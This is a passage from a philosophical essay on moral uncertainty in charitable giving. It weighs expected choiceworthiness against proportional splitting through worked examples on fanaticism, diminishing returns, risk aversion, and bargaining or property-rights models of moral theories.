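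Much of this dispute doesn't affect whether to split, though. Suppose one unit of value on B matters as much as *k* units on A. Each unit of resources moved to A's use then adds 2.4 − 1.6*k* to expected choiceworthiness, so everything should go to A's use if *k* is below 1.5 and to B's if *k* is above 1.5. If an agent doesn't know *k*, she can average over the values she thinks possible, and expected choiceworthiness still changes in a straight line as resources move. Which use should get everything may depend on whether she averages in A's units or B's, but the line is straight in both cases. Normalising the theories' scales before averaging can also change which use should get everything.

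So uncertainty about the exchange rate affects which use gets everything, but gives her no reason to divide. To avoid giving everything to one use on these grounds, she would have to hold that there is no exchange rate. She then couldn't use MEC to decide, which would leave proportional splitting open without giving her a reason to choose it.

### Bets that never average out

Lloyd also points out that moral doubts don't average out over many choices. By contrast, someone who bets repeatedly on the rolls of a die has a good reason to maximise expected utility. The rolls are independent, so by the law of large numbers she will almost certainly end up with more in total than under any other policy.

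Suppose the agent in the 60/40 case had 1,000 separate endowments of 100 units, each with an independent 60% chance that A's use was better. Always backing A would average about 340 per endowment, and always splitting would average about 308. Splitting would almost certainly do worse overall. But if she is unsure which of theories A and B is true, the same theory is true for every endowment. Backing A would then yield either 500 every time or 100 every time. However often she chooses, there is a 40% chance that she would have done better by splitting.

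This removes one justification for MEC, but the same is true of plenty of empirical uncertainty. The thousandth digit of π stays the same however often people bet on it. A civilisation that is unsure whether star systems are easy to defend will also be wrong everywhere if it is wrong at all. If repetition were the only reason to maximise expected utility, there would be no reason to do so in one-off decisions, and few of the theory's defenders think that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that foundational treatments usually derive the theory from axioms about consistent choice instead. Under one of these, the sure-thing principle, an agent should choose an option if she should choose it supposing that some event she can't influence happens, and also supposing that it doesn't. The principle applies even if she faces the choice only once.

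Kaczmarek and colleagues raise a different objection, that MEC finds the best gamble when a morally uncertain person needs the best compromise. They quote MacAskill, who once described moral uncertainty as a search for "the best compromise" among theories, much like voting among people with different preferences. But he applied the voting comparison to theories that only rank options, and he favours MEC for theories with comparable magnitudes. Whether a compromise is the right aim depends on whether a theory is enough like a person to have a claim on the outcome. Kaczmarek and colleagues also object that the gambling analogy rules out proportional splitting, but this will persuade only those who already think splitting is right.

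Lloyd's last disanalogy between moral and empirical uncertainty concerns a regress. How cautious to be about empirical risks is partly a moral question, and someone might be unsure whether to be risk-neutral or risk-averse. If both kinds of uncertainty call for the same treatment, she should then be unsure whether to be risk-neutral or risk-averse about her moral uncertainty, unsure how to handle that uncertainty in turn, and so on without end. Lloyd suggests that if she gave up the analogy, she could be certain of one rule for moral uncertainty and stop there. But it is hard to see where she would get that certainty. Someone unsure whether to split or to maximise seems to face a similar regress whether or not she accepts the analogy.

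### When a long shot takes everything

When the agent had a credence of only 0.01 in a third theory, C, with very high stakes, MEC gave all 100 units to C's use. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and it can happen at any credence above zero if the stakes are high enough. At a credence of one in a million, C's use would still beat A's if it were worth more than about 3.4 million per unit.

Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who is extremely confident that she should give to the Against Malaria Foundation, where her money will save a child's life. She has also seen evidence that an "Against Hell Foundation" reliably converts people to a religion she has almost no faith in. If that religion is true, each convert escapes eternal damnation. The stakes on the religious view are so much higher that even a tiny credence in it could determine where her money goes.

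The problem can be most acute where theories are easiest to compare. In the dispute under Dickens's post, both views place the same value on helping people alive today and differ only over whether later generations also count. If the commenter's figures were reversed, so that the view that counts everyone had a credence of only 10%, the long-run effects of a donation would still outweigh its short-run effects whenever they were more than ten times as large. When two theories differ only in how many beings matter, far more will often be at stake under the more inclusive one, so it may determine the choice under MEC even if the agent thinks it improbable.

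MacAskill and Ord discuss a version with infinite stakes. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone mild harm. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which he should lie, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong. If absolutism makes the lie infinitely bad, then lying has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, so maximising expected choiceworthiness requires Doug to let the ten people die.

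The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested accepting such conclusions "however counterintuitive" they may seem. MacAskill and Ord object that this would break MEC altogether, because Doug should also have some credence in a view on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely good and some chance of being infinitely bad, so no option has a defined expected value.

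Their objection doesn't apply to finite stakes, where accepting fanaticism is at least consistent. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must hold that below some probability, no increase in the stakes can make up for a further fall in the odds. Capping utility is one way to get this result, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent with such a cap becomes extremely risk-averse as outcomes approach it. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider the question unsettled.

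Ross also proposed that a rational person would have at most an infinitesimal credence in fanatical theories. MacAskill and Ord find this overconfident, because serious philosophers such as Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe seem to have held absolutist views. Their main reply is that fanaticism is also a problem for empirical uncertainty. Nobody should completely rule out an infinitely good heaven open only to churchgoers, and decision theorists have found no wholly satisfactory way to stop that possibility from dominating every choice. They say that whatever solves the problem there will also work for moral uncertainty. This defends the analogy between the two kinds of uncertainty better than it defends MEC, since an agent who has to act before anyone finds the solution still doesn't know what to do.

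MacAskill and Ord also argue that Doug's case depends on how he compares the theories. They first assumed that utilitarianism and absolutism give a life the same value. The theories might instead count a lie as equally bad, and on Doug's utilitarianism, losing ten lives is as bad as telling 100 lies. If his credence in this version of utilitarianism is even 1/99 of his credence in absolutism, he should lie according to MEC. MacAskill and Ord admit that the original comparison seems more natural to them.

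Even without these manoeuvres, proportional splitting limits the resources that go to an unlikely theory with high stakes. A theory with a credence of 0.01 gets one unit in every hundred, however high its stakes. The agent still spends that unit on something she is 99% sure is worthless, and if the theory is true, she has given only one unit to a cause that should have received all of them.

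## When do diminishing returns or aversion to risk justify splitting?

MEC led the agent to give all 100 units to one use in the 60/40 case because the hundredth unit spent on a use did as much good as the first and she cared only about the expected total. If either condition fails, she may have a reason to split.

Diminishing returns and aversion to risk are different reasons to split, though people often conflate them. Returns diminish when, according to a given theory, each extra unit of resources does less good than the last. Aversion to risk is the agent's attitude to not knowing which theory is true, and she can have it even when every unit does the same amount of good. The two can justify quite different splits.

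### Diminishing returns

Suppose that on theory A, giving *x* units to A's use has a value of ln *x*, the natural logarithm of *x*, and B's use is worthless. Suppose that the reverse holds on theory B. An extra unit is then worth about 1/*x*, so it does roughly a tenth as much good when a use already has 100 units as when it has 10. If the agent gives *x* units to A's use and the rest to B's, the expected choiceworthiness is:

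0.6 ln *x* + 0.4 ln(100 − *x*)

She should move units into A's use as long as each one adds more there than it would in B's. An extra unit adds 0.6/*x* in A's use and 0.4/(100 − *x*) in B's, and these are equal when *x* = 60. So MEC recommends exactly the proportional split.

The logarithm belongs to a family of functions that economists use for diminishing returns, *x*^(1−*e*)/(1−*e*), where *e* measures how quickly the returns diminish. The formula is undefined at *e* = 1, where the logarithm replaces it. An extra unit is worth *x*^(−*e*) to a use that already has *x* units. MEC equalises the credence-weighted value of the last unit in each use, so a theory with credence *p* gets a share proportional to *p*^(1/*e*). For credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the split is 69/31 at *e* = 0.5, 60/40 at *e* = 1, and 55/45 at *e* = 2. As *e* approaches zero, returns become linear and the share going to A's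 use approaches 100%.

Diminishing returns therefore favour splitting in general, but they favour proportional splitting only at one rate. Getting the rate slightly wrong lowers expected choiceworthiness only a little. At *e* = 1, an even split of 100 units has the same expected choiceworthiness as a proportional split of 98.

The exact match with credences also depends on each theory assigning no value to the other's preferred use. In the original 60/40 case, each theory valued a unit at 5 in its preferred use and 1 in the other. If those values multiply the logarithm of the amount given to each use, the weights on the two uses are 3.4 and 2.6, the same as the earlier expected values, and the split is 57/43.

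The split also depends on the stakes. If every amount of resources is worth *s* times as much on a theory, that theory's share is proportional to (*ps*)^(1/*e*). Doubling the stakes on B changes the logarithmic split from 60/40 to 43/57. Theory C, the long shot, has a credence of 0.01. If the stakes are 1,000 on C and 5 on each of A and B, C's use gets about 67 of the 100 units in the logarithmic case and about 50 at *e* = 2. That is less fanatical than giving it all 100, but still far more than the 1 unit that would match its credence.

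Diminishing returns also depend on what everyone else spends. Suppose other donors have already put 100 units into A's use and nothing into B's. With logarithmic returns, MEC favours a 60/40 division of all 200 units, or 120 for A's use and 80 for B's, so the agent should give 20 of her 100 units to A's use and 80 to B's. If others have instead put 10,000 units into each use, A's use is about 2,000 units short of its share, and she should give it all 100. Diminishing returns may justify proportional shares of total spending on the two uses, but a donor who contributes a tiny part of that total, like Landsburg's small donor, should usually pick one.

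Returns can diminish because further gains become harder to achieve or because they count for less under a theory. A health charity may run out of cheap ways to save lives, even though each life matters as much as the last. Under some theories, the thousandth beautiful landscape may add less value than the first, however cheap it is to preserve. MEC treats both kinds of diminishing returns alike, but either can occur without the other, and a donor who has run out of cheap opportunities may find new ones.

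MEC can recommend a split even if only one of the theories has diminishing returns. Lloyd considers a version of J's case in which the theory favouring health charities is averse to risk over donations and the theory favouring climate charities is neutral. Suppose J has $100, and value on the health theory is the square root of the fraction of this sum given to health, while value on the climate theory is the fraction given to climate. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, MEC gives $56 to health and $44 to climate. If J then received another $100 and a dollar bought the same as before, MEC would give all of it to climate, because the value of a dollar there never falls. This pattern could matter greatly for very large endowments, depending on which moral views have diminishing returns at that scale.

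### Aversion to moral risk

Now suppose that returns are linear again, so that giving *h* units to A's use produces a total of 100 + 4*h* if A is true and 500 − 4*h* if B is true. Giving everything to A's use has a 60% chance of producing 500 and a 40% chance of producing 100. A risk-averse agent might prefer a smaller expected total with less variation.

One way to represent this, which expected utility theory allows, is to apply a concave function to each total before weighting it by credence. Such a function rises more and more slowly, so a gain matters less to her when the total is already high.

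With a square root, giving everything to A's use scores 0.6√500 + 0.4√100 = 17.4. The 60/40 split scores slightly higher, at 17.5. The best allocation gives A's use about 79 units and scores 17.7.

For other functions in the same family, the agent does best when the total on A is 1.5^(1/*e*) times the total on B, if she has enough units to reach that ratio. The two totals always add up to 600 in this case, so with a logarithm they should be 360 and 240, which means giving 65 units to A's use. The table compares this with the earlier calculation, in which returns diminish within each theory, the stakes are equal and each theory places no value on the other's use.

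| *e* | Units to A's use, diminishing returns | Units to A's use, risk aversion in the 60/40 case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 84 | 100 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 69 | 79 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 60 | 65 |
| 2 | 55 | 58 |
| Very large | 50 | 50 |

Mild risk aversion, with *e* at about 0.25 or less, doesn't lead to splitting. The shares match the credences only when *e* is about 1.5, and that figure depends on the 5-to-1 ratio. If a unit in the favoured use were worth only twice as much as a unit in the other, an agent using the logarithm would give A's use 80 units instead of 65. At the other extreme, an agent who cares only about the worst case splits evenly whatever her credences are, even if she is 99% sure of A.

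So risk aversion supports splitting, though rarely in proportion to credence. Unexpectedly, it can also reduce a theory's share when that theory's stakes rise. Suppose that each theory values only its own use, *e* is 2, and the value of every unit according to B then doubles. If *e* measures diminishing returns, B's share rises from 45 to 54, because there is now more to gain there. If *e* measures risk aversion, B's share falls from 45 to 37. Fewer units are now needed to secure a decent total if B is true, so the agent can use more to guard against A being true. With a logarithm, the stakes make no difference to how a risk-averse agent splits the resources.

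The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a different account of risk aversion, which adjusts the weight given to probabilities and leaves the totals unchanged. The agent starts with the worst total she could get, then adds the possible improvement over it, multiplied by a function of its probability. If the function squares the probability, a 0.6 chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 0.36.

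On this account, giving everything to A's use guarantees 100 and offers a 0.6 chance of 400 more, so it is worth 100 + 0.36 × 400 = 244. The 60/40 split guarantees 260 and offers a 0.6 chance of another 80, so it is worth about 289. An even split guarantees 300 and is the best option.

Each unit moved from an even split towards A's use lowers the guaranteed total by 4 and raises the possible improvement by 8. For Buchak's agent, the move is worthwhile only if she gives a 0.6 chance a weight of more than 0.5. She will therefore either split evenly or give everything to A's use, depending on how cautious she is. She would accept a 60/40 split only if those two options are tied. If her risk function squares probabilities, she splits evenly at any credence in A between about 0.29 and 0.71. Buchak's theory allows for more kinds of risk aversion, but in this case it gives less support to proportional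 shares.

Buchak's account is also a problem for anyone who accepts the usual axioms of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "global" forms of risk aversion like this one typically violate the sure-thing principle. That principle was one of the reasons for applying expected utility theory to one-off decisions.

### Being cautious on other people's behalf

Most people accept that someone may be cautious with her own money. A second thousand pounds usually improves her life less than the first, so a risk-averse policy serves her well. It is less clear that she may be cautious with other people's welfare.

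In *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, Karthik Tadepalli tries to justify spreading charitable money over several causes. He sets aside diminishing returns because they would support a balanced allocation without any further judgment about values. If returns don't diminish, a funder who maximises expected value backs a single cause, but one who wants to limit her worst shortfall from the best possible allocation should divide her money.

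In the 60/40 case, this shortfall is 4 for each unit given to B's use if A is true, and the same for each unit given to A's use if B is true, so an even split minimises the largest possible shortfall. In Tadepalli's more general case, each cause's value per dollar lies between zero and an upper bound, and the rule divides money in proportion to the upper bounds. He concedes that a funder has to choose these bounds arbitrarily. The rule then ignores how likely she thinks they are.

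Tadepalli also simulated a risk-averse funder and compared several simple rules with the allocation that maximised her expected utility. Dividing money in proportion to the best guess of each cause's value came closest to that allocation, by average squared error. Putting everything into the apparently best cause matched it exactly more often, but had larger errors. This is evidence that a proportional rule can be a decent approximation for someone already risk-averse. But the proportions follow estimates of value rather than credences in moral theories, and the simulation gives no reason to be risk-averse.

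A commenter on the post argued this last point with an example. Suppose you can either take a 60% chance of helping two people, with nobody helped otherwise, or help one of them for certain, chosen by a coin toss. Each person has a 60% chance of getting help under the gamble and a 50% chance under the safe option, so both would want you to gamble. But a sufficiently risk-averse helper chooses the safe option, and it is hard to see who benefits from that caution. Valuing outcomes by the square root of the number of people helped is enough to produce this choice, since 0.6 × √2 is about 0.85, which is less than 1. Any *e* above about 0.26 has the same result.

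Tadepalli replied that risk neutrality has unpalatable implications too. In the St Petersburg gamble, the prize is £2 with probability 1/2, £4 with probability 1/4, £8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so a risk-neutral agent should pay any finite price to play. The commenter answered that risk aversion alone doesn't solve this problem. Even if utility is the logarithm of the prize, expected utility is still infinite if the prizes grow fast enough.

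Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, also distinguishes choices that affect oneself from choices that affect others. He argues that when lotteries affect other people, we should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare. In simplified cases, a donor should therefore support a single charity, though Snowden allows that there may be good reasons to support several in more realistic cases.

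These objections seem strong against risk aversion about empirical outcomes but apply less directly to moral uncertainty. If J moves money from climate charities to health charities, some people gain and others lose, and no group of beneficiaries unanimously prefers that she give everything to one cause. The nearest equivalent of the commenter's case would be an allocation that is worse than some alternative on every theory she finds credible. An agent with no empirical doubts will never choose such an allocation, because any increasing function of the totals is higher for an alternative that is better on every theory.

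But the problem can return when there are also empirical risks. Suppose theories A and B agree about the value of helping the two people in the commenter's example, and both recommend maximising the expected number helped. An agent who applies a square root to every outcome will choose the safe option, contrary to both theories. She can avoid this by calculating each option's expected value on each theory first, then applying the square root. She would then be averse to risk from uncertainty about which theory is true, but neutral about all other risks.

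That would mean treating moral doubt differently from empirical doubt, and MacAskill and colleagues' case for MEC depended on treating them alike. Sophie, who can't tell whether her doubts about chickens are moral or empirical, also wouldn't know how cautious to be.

### Improving the world or making a difference

In the 60/40 case, the totals include only the value that the agent's own 100 units produce. A benevolent agent might care about how good the world is as a whole, including the parts she can't influence.

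This greatly changes the calculations. Suppose that on each theory the world contains another 1,000 units of value whatever she does. The totals are now 1,100 + 4*h* on one theory and 1,500 − 4*h* on the other, and with a logarithmic function she should give everything to A's use. This holds whenever the background value is at least 700 on both theories, because her 100 units can change the total by only a modest fraction, and over that range the logarithm is close to a straight line. An ordinary donor's gift is tiny compared with everything else of value, so this kind of risk aversion almost never justifies splitting it. It may justify splitting for an agent who controls most of what there is.

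In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that the usual case for diversifying depends on confusing these two aims. In their example, Mustafa has $1,000 to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, or both. He thinks the first is slightly more cost-effective in expectation, but that each has a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run. The chance that his money achieves nothing is therefore 50% if he supports one charity, but might be only 25% if he supports both.

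Many donors find this a good reason to split. But Greaves and colleagues point out that the risk Mustafa reduces is that he himself makes no difference. They call aversion to this risk "difference-making risk aversion" and argue that it can't be an expression of pure benevolence. If he were instead averse to risk about the overall goodness of the world, no similar argument for splitting would work.

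One of their arguments uses a coin toss. The version below uses new names for the options and the smallest whole-number bonus.

| Option | Value of the world, heads | Value of the world, tails | Difference made, heads | Difference made, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Swing | 10 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The world has an equal chance of being worth 20 or 10 under Steady, and 21 or 10 under Swing. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose Swing, which is at least as likely to reach any level of value and more likely to reach 21. But someone who applies a square root to the difference she makes will choose Steady because it guarantees her a difference of 10, even though it makes the world's prospects worse.

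The other argument concerns groups. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both choose the risky project, they save four lives for certain. If each wants to be confident of making a difference himself, they both choose the safe one, and still save four lives but do the harm twice.

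Something similar can happen with moral doubts. Suppose two donors each have 50 units and equal credence in A and B, and dividing a gift wastes one unit on administration. If both donors split their gifts, each use gets 49 units. If one donor supports A's use and the other supports B's, each use gets 50. The second arrangement is better on both theories, but each donor must accept an even chance that the cause she supported was the wrong one.

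Greaves and colleagues do not conclude that it is wrong to want to make a difference. They leave open that considerations other than benevolence matter, and discuss whether a desire for a meaningful life might justify wanting to make a difference. *Better difference-making views*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes repairs to such views. One is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them with the outcomes of doing nothing. In the coin example, Steady then improves on doing nothing by 10 at both levels, and Swing improves on it by 10 and 11, so the agent correctly chooses Swing. The repair works by making the agent care less about which differences are hers, but caring about this was much of the original appeal of splitting.

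A donor can therefore defend splitting on grounds of risk if she admits she wants to be reasonably sure of having done some good herself. A donor who cares only about the good of others will usually need another reason to split.

### How cautious should the agent be?

So far we have chosen *e* freely, and in the 60/40 case that choice can put A's share anywhere from 50 to 100 units. The commenter on Tadepalli's post observed that the right degree of caution looks like a question for ethics. Utilitarians add up everyone's welfare, while prioritarians first apply a concave function to each person's welfare, so that benefits to people who are worse off count for more. Whether to apply a concave function to the sum when the sum is uncertain seems to be a dispute of the same kind.

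If so, an agent with moral doubts should probably also doubt how to treat risk, which leads to the regress that Lloyd described. Suppose she has credence 0.5 that she should be risk-neutral, which means giving A's use all 100 units, and 0.5 that she should use a logarithm, which means giving it 65. To handle that doubt, she must again choose between risk neutrality and the logarithm.

*Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) has a chapter on this regress and possible ways out of it. One possibility is that the disagreement might shrink at each level until it no longer matters, as it does in this example. The value of an allocation here is the guaranteed total that the agent would accept in exchange for it. Giving everything to A's use is worth 340 on the risk-neutral rule and 263 on the logarithmic rule. If she treats her doubt about the rules neutrally, she averages these figures and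 gets 301. If she treats it logarithmically, she takes their geometric mean and gets 299. One level further up, both rules give about 300. If she values every allocation this way, the best one gives A's use between 77 and 78 units.

The example is an easy case because both rules assign a guaranteed total to each allocation. By contrast, MFT only identifies the option that the favourite theory ranks highest. If the agent also has some credence in MFT, it isn't clear what she should average, and nothing ensures that the levels will converge.

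Some philosophers take the regress to show that at least one rule must apply to an agent whatever she believes about it. Harman and Weatherson could say that this rule is morality itself, in which case the agent's moral doubts are irrelevant. Tarsney defends a more modest view, "enkratic externalism", which holds that rationality requires people to act in line with their beliefs about what is worth choosing, even if they doubt that requirement. That would stop the regress without making moral beliefs irrelevant. But the agent still wouldn't know what *e* is, so she could be subject to a correct rule about moral risk and have no idea whether it recommends 65 units or 100.

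Attitudes other than risk aversion also face the regress, but it still makes precise shares hard to defend. An agent who uses a logarithm to give A's use exactly 65 units is being very precise about a quantity she has little idea how to determine.

In *Against Moral Hedging* (2015), Nissan-Rozen gives a counterexample to maximising expected moral value and to a larger family of rules for moral uncertainty. He suggests that these rules fail because comparisons of moral value between theories are meaningless. If he is right about comparisons, most of the calculations in this section are meaningless too. Someone who can't compare the stakes on A with the stakes on B can't equalise the value of the last unit across them, or take the square root of each total and add the results.

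The logarithm is a partial exception. Doubling every total on theory B adds the same amount to the logarithm of each one, so every allocation's score rises equally and the ranking stays the same. A risk-averse agent who uses a logarithm therefore doesn't need an exchange rate between the theories, but she still has to decide what counts as zero on each. If she adds 400 to every total on both theories, A's share rises from 65 units to 85. She would also need to explain why she chose the logarithm. If she chose it to avoid comparing the theories, her attitude to risk is no longer what justifies the split.

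## Can each theory be owed a share in proportion to its credence?

Diminishing returns and risk aversion lead to shares proportional to credence only if their curves have the right shape. A more direct defence of proportional shares is that each theory has a claim to its share, even if every unit of resources does the same amount of good and the agent is indifferent to risk.

This defence starts from an intuition about a case that Kaczmarek and colleagues call Torn Up. Jane is going to give away her fortune, and she finds two moral theories plausible. One implies that she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, and the other that she should support local soup kitchens. After long deliberation, she still can't decide between them. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should divide the fortune in proportion to her credences.

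They also stipulate that Jane is sure it is wrong to make a sacrifice that does less good than it could, so she knows that any division is wrong on both theories. That doesn't refute the intuition, because Jill was right to prescribe a drug she knew was not the best. But Jill's safe drug was almost as good as a cure, while a proportional split can be far from the best option on either theory. Anyone defending the split has to explain why Jane should accept so much less.

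### Theories as owners

Lloyd's explanation is the Property Rights Theory, which works in four steps:

1. For each moral theory the agent finds credible, imagine an owner who is certain that the theory is true and ranks outcomes exactly as it does.
2. Give each owner a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in the theory.
3. Let the owners spend their shares in any way the agent could, and let them trade or sign contracts with each other.
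4. Add up what the owners do. That is what the agent should do.

In the 60/40 case, A's owner has 60 units and B's owner has 40. Moving a unit from one use to the other makes one owner better off by 4 and the other worse off by 4, so no trade would benefit both. Each spends her own units on her favoured use, so the agent should split 60/40.

Lloyd argues for this model by analogy with economics. People in any society want more than its resources can provide, and property rights and markets are one way to settle who gets what. Moral uncertainty is partly a problem of scarcity too. If J had unlimited money, she could fund both health and climate charities until neither could use any more, and her doubts about which mattered more would make no difference. Lloyd adds that moral uncertainty feels like being pulled in different directions by parts of oneself, such as a dominant utilitarian part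 and a smaller Kantian one.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant later developed this idea into the Moral Marketplace Theory. The owners and their shares are the same, and the owners depart from the proportional split only for a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that at least one of them prefers and none disprefers. That lets them avoid some wasteful splits. If several deals are possible, the theory selects one with the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. For two owners, this is the allocation *x* that maximises the product of their gains:

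(V_A(*x*) − V_A(*d*)) × (V_B(*x*) − V_B(*d*))

V_A and V_B are the values of an allocation according to the two theories, and *d* is the disagreement point, the outcome if the owners reach no agreement. A deal with gains of 4 and 4 has a product of 16, so it beats a deal with gains of 2 and 6, whose product is 12. In the Moral Marketplace Theory, *d* is the proportional split.

Lloyd's earlier theory uses a different rule, which needs only the owners' rankings. Each owner begins by insisting on her favourite deal, and all of them lower their demands at the same pace until some deal satisfies everyone. The advantage is that the rule also covers theories that only rank options, which the Moral Marketplace Theory leaves out, and theories that treat risk the way Buchak describes.

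### What happens if nobody agrees

Both theories followed earlier work by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. They also imagine that theories bargain, but in their model a credence measures bargaining power and doesn't confer ownership of anything. Each theory's gain is raised to the power of its credence before the gains are multiplied. Taking the logarithm of that product gives:

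0.6 ln(V_A(*x*) − V_A(*d*)) + 0.4 ln(V_B(*x*) − V_B(*d*))

This is the same formula that a risk-averse agent gets by using a logarithm and setting each theory's zero at the value of the disagreement point. Bargaining theory therefore gives her a reason to use a logarithm, which her attitude to risk did not. But she still needs to know where zero is, and that now depends on what would happen if the bargaining failed.

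Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that there is any fact about which disagreement point is correct, since the bargaining is "only metaphorical". They suggest choosing whichever one gives the most satisfactory results, and they consider three. Under "random dictator", a lottery weighted by credence puts one theory in charge of everything. Under "anti-utopia", the outcome is as bad, according to each theory, as that theory's worst available option. Under the third, the agent does nothing.

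The choice matters in the version of J's case where value increases with the square root of spending under the health theory and linearly under the climate theory. The table shows the percentage that goes to the theory with a credence of 0.6, assuming that unspent money is worthless under both theories.

| Disagreement point | Theory A's share in the 60/40 case | Health theory's share in J's case |
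|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | 60 | 50 |
| Anti-utopia | 60 | 43 |
| Do nothing | 65 | 43 |
| Proportional split | 60 | 60 |

Lloyd uses J's case to criticise Greaves and Cotton-Barratt. Under random dictator, the health theory has a 60% chance of controlling all the money, which is worth 0.6 on that theory. The theory values a share of the money at its square root, so a guaranteed 36% is just as good. The climate theory is neutral about risk, so on that theory the lottery is worth a guaranteed 40%. Any division that gives health between 36% and 60% is therefore at least as good as the lottery on both theories, and the bargaining formula selects about 50%. (Lloyd says that health also gets half if anti-utopia is the disagreement point, but the formula gives three-sevenths.) The health theory thus loses a sixth of its 60% share because it is averse to risk, and Lloyd sees no reason why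 risk aversion should reduce its share. If the disagreement point is the proportional split instead of the lottery, the health theory keeps its 60%.

This objection is strongest if the square root represents only caution about risk. If it represents how much good the money does, the last dollars given to health achieve less than the first, and moving some of them to climate, as MEC also does, seems reasonable.

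Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of MEC to their own bargaining theory. One reason is a case in which James is unsure whether to give his philanthropic budget to poverty relief or animal welfare. If value is linear on both theories, the bargaining theory can recommend splitting the budget, but it ranks a 60/40 split equally with tossing a weighted coin that gives poverty relief the whole budget with probability 0.6. They doubt that people who want to split would be just as happy to toss the coin. Lloyd isn't sure he shares this intuition. His own theory doesn't clearly avoid the problem, because if the owners agreed to toss the coin, neither would expect to lose.

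### Three claimed advantages

Kaczmarek and colleagues give reasons to accept the ownership model that don't depend on the intuition about Jane. One is that it doesn't require intertheoretic comparisons. Multiplying every value on theory B by ten would multiply the product of the gains by ten for every deal, so the same deal would still win. Similarly, two people can haggle over a car without knowing which of them would enjoy it more. The model avoids intertheoretic comparisons by ignoring differences in stakes between theories.

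Another claimed advantage is resistance to fanaticism. The owner of an unlikely theory starts with a tiny share and can get more only if the others agree. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that bargaining alone doesn't guarantee this resistance. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.99 in theory A. On theory A, option 1 is better than option 2 by one unit, and a failure to agree would be 1,000 units worse than either. On the other theory, option 2 is better by one unit, and a failure to agree is no worse than option 1. Their formula selects option 2, because theory A has more to lose from disagreement and is therefore in a much weaker bargaining position.

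Using the proportional split as the disagreement point doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose theory C has a credence of 0.01 and, according to theory A, C's favoured use does 100 units of harm for every unit of resources spent. Each unit of resources is worth 5 to A's owner, so she would give up as many as 20 of hers to prevent C's owner from spending her one unit that way. If C's owner likes some harmless use half as much, she will accept any offer of more than one unit. She could then end up controlling about a fifth of the resources. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a post about a related model, suggests stipulating that the imaginary negotiators don't blackmail each other, though it says this isn't fully specified. A ban on blackmail might not help here, because C's owner actually wants to do the harmful thing.

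The third advantage is that the model limits how much morality can demand. George has saved a few thousand dollars for a car when he gets a letter from the Against Malaria Foundation asking him to save a child's life. He mostly believes a common-sense morality on which he may give the money or keep it, but he has some credence in Singer's view that he must give it. Giving is certain to be permissible and keeping the money might be gravely wrong, so MEC seems to require him to give all of it, however small his credence in Singer's view. In the Moral Marketplace Theory, the common-sense owner is indifferent about what happens to her share, so George may give everything, or give only Singer's share and put the rest towards the car. In an early sketch of this approach published by the Happier Lives Institute, someone with a credence of 0.1 in Singer's view gives away about a tenth of her resources,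 and perhaps slightly more.

The result of this compromise, which many people will find sensible, depends on which resources the owners hold. Lloyd includes a person's working hours as well as her wealth after necessary living costs. On that view, if she has a credence of 0.1 in a demanding theory, the theory's owner gets a tenth of her working hours and a tenth of that wealth.

### Is the intuition a bad habit?

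The intuition about Jane may come from the same bias that leads retirement savers to spread their money evenly, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the savers' habit is irrational for a reason that doesn't apply to her. Their result depends on which funds are offered, whereas Jane's division between her two theories wouldn't change if another soup kitchen opened. Her case is closer to the experiments in which people divided resources in proportion to probabilities. Those subjects used the right numbers in the wrong way, and Jane may be doing the same.

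Lloyd's reply that the moral intuition survives reflection seems inadequate. People can learn that splitting a bet loses money because they eventually see the results. Nobody finds out which moral theory was true, so a mistaken intuition about moral uncertainty could survive any amount of reflection.

Comparing intuitions about matched moral and empirical cases would be a better test. The Happier Lives Institute paper compares two cases, but both involve empirical uncertainty. In the first, you can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives. In the second, you can save one life for certain or convert someone to a religion that you think has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and according to which saving a soul is worth a billion lives. The paper judges the long shot reasonable in the first case and a mistake in the second. Because whether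 souls go to hell is a question of fact, this difference can't show that moral uncertainty is special.

The moral and empirical versions of J's case make a cleaner comparison. If people wanted to split only in the moral version, even after seeing what would be lost by splitting, that would support Lloyd. None of these authors reports a survey of this kind. The intuition about Torn Up could also have other explanations. Jane's fortune might be large enough for returns to diminish, and the children and the people at the soup kitchen might each seem to deserve some help. The intuition is some evidence for proportional splitting, but it seems too weak to support the view by itself.

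### Why would a theory own anything?

Kaczmarek and colleagues say that their theory "builds in" proportional splitting as the default, so the model can't provide independent evidence that the default is right. The case for the default depends entirely on the second step, which gives each owner a share equal to the credence in her theory.

The analogy with markets doesn't support that step. Trade can lead to Pareto improvements from any initial distribution of property, even a very unjust one. Lloyd calls the credence-sized share a theory's "fair share", but it is unclear to whom it is fair. A theory has no interests and can't be wronged, so it has no complaint like that of a person who loses her property.

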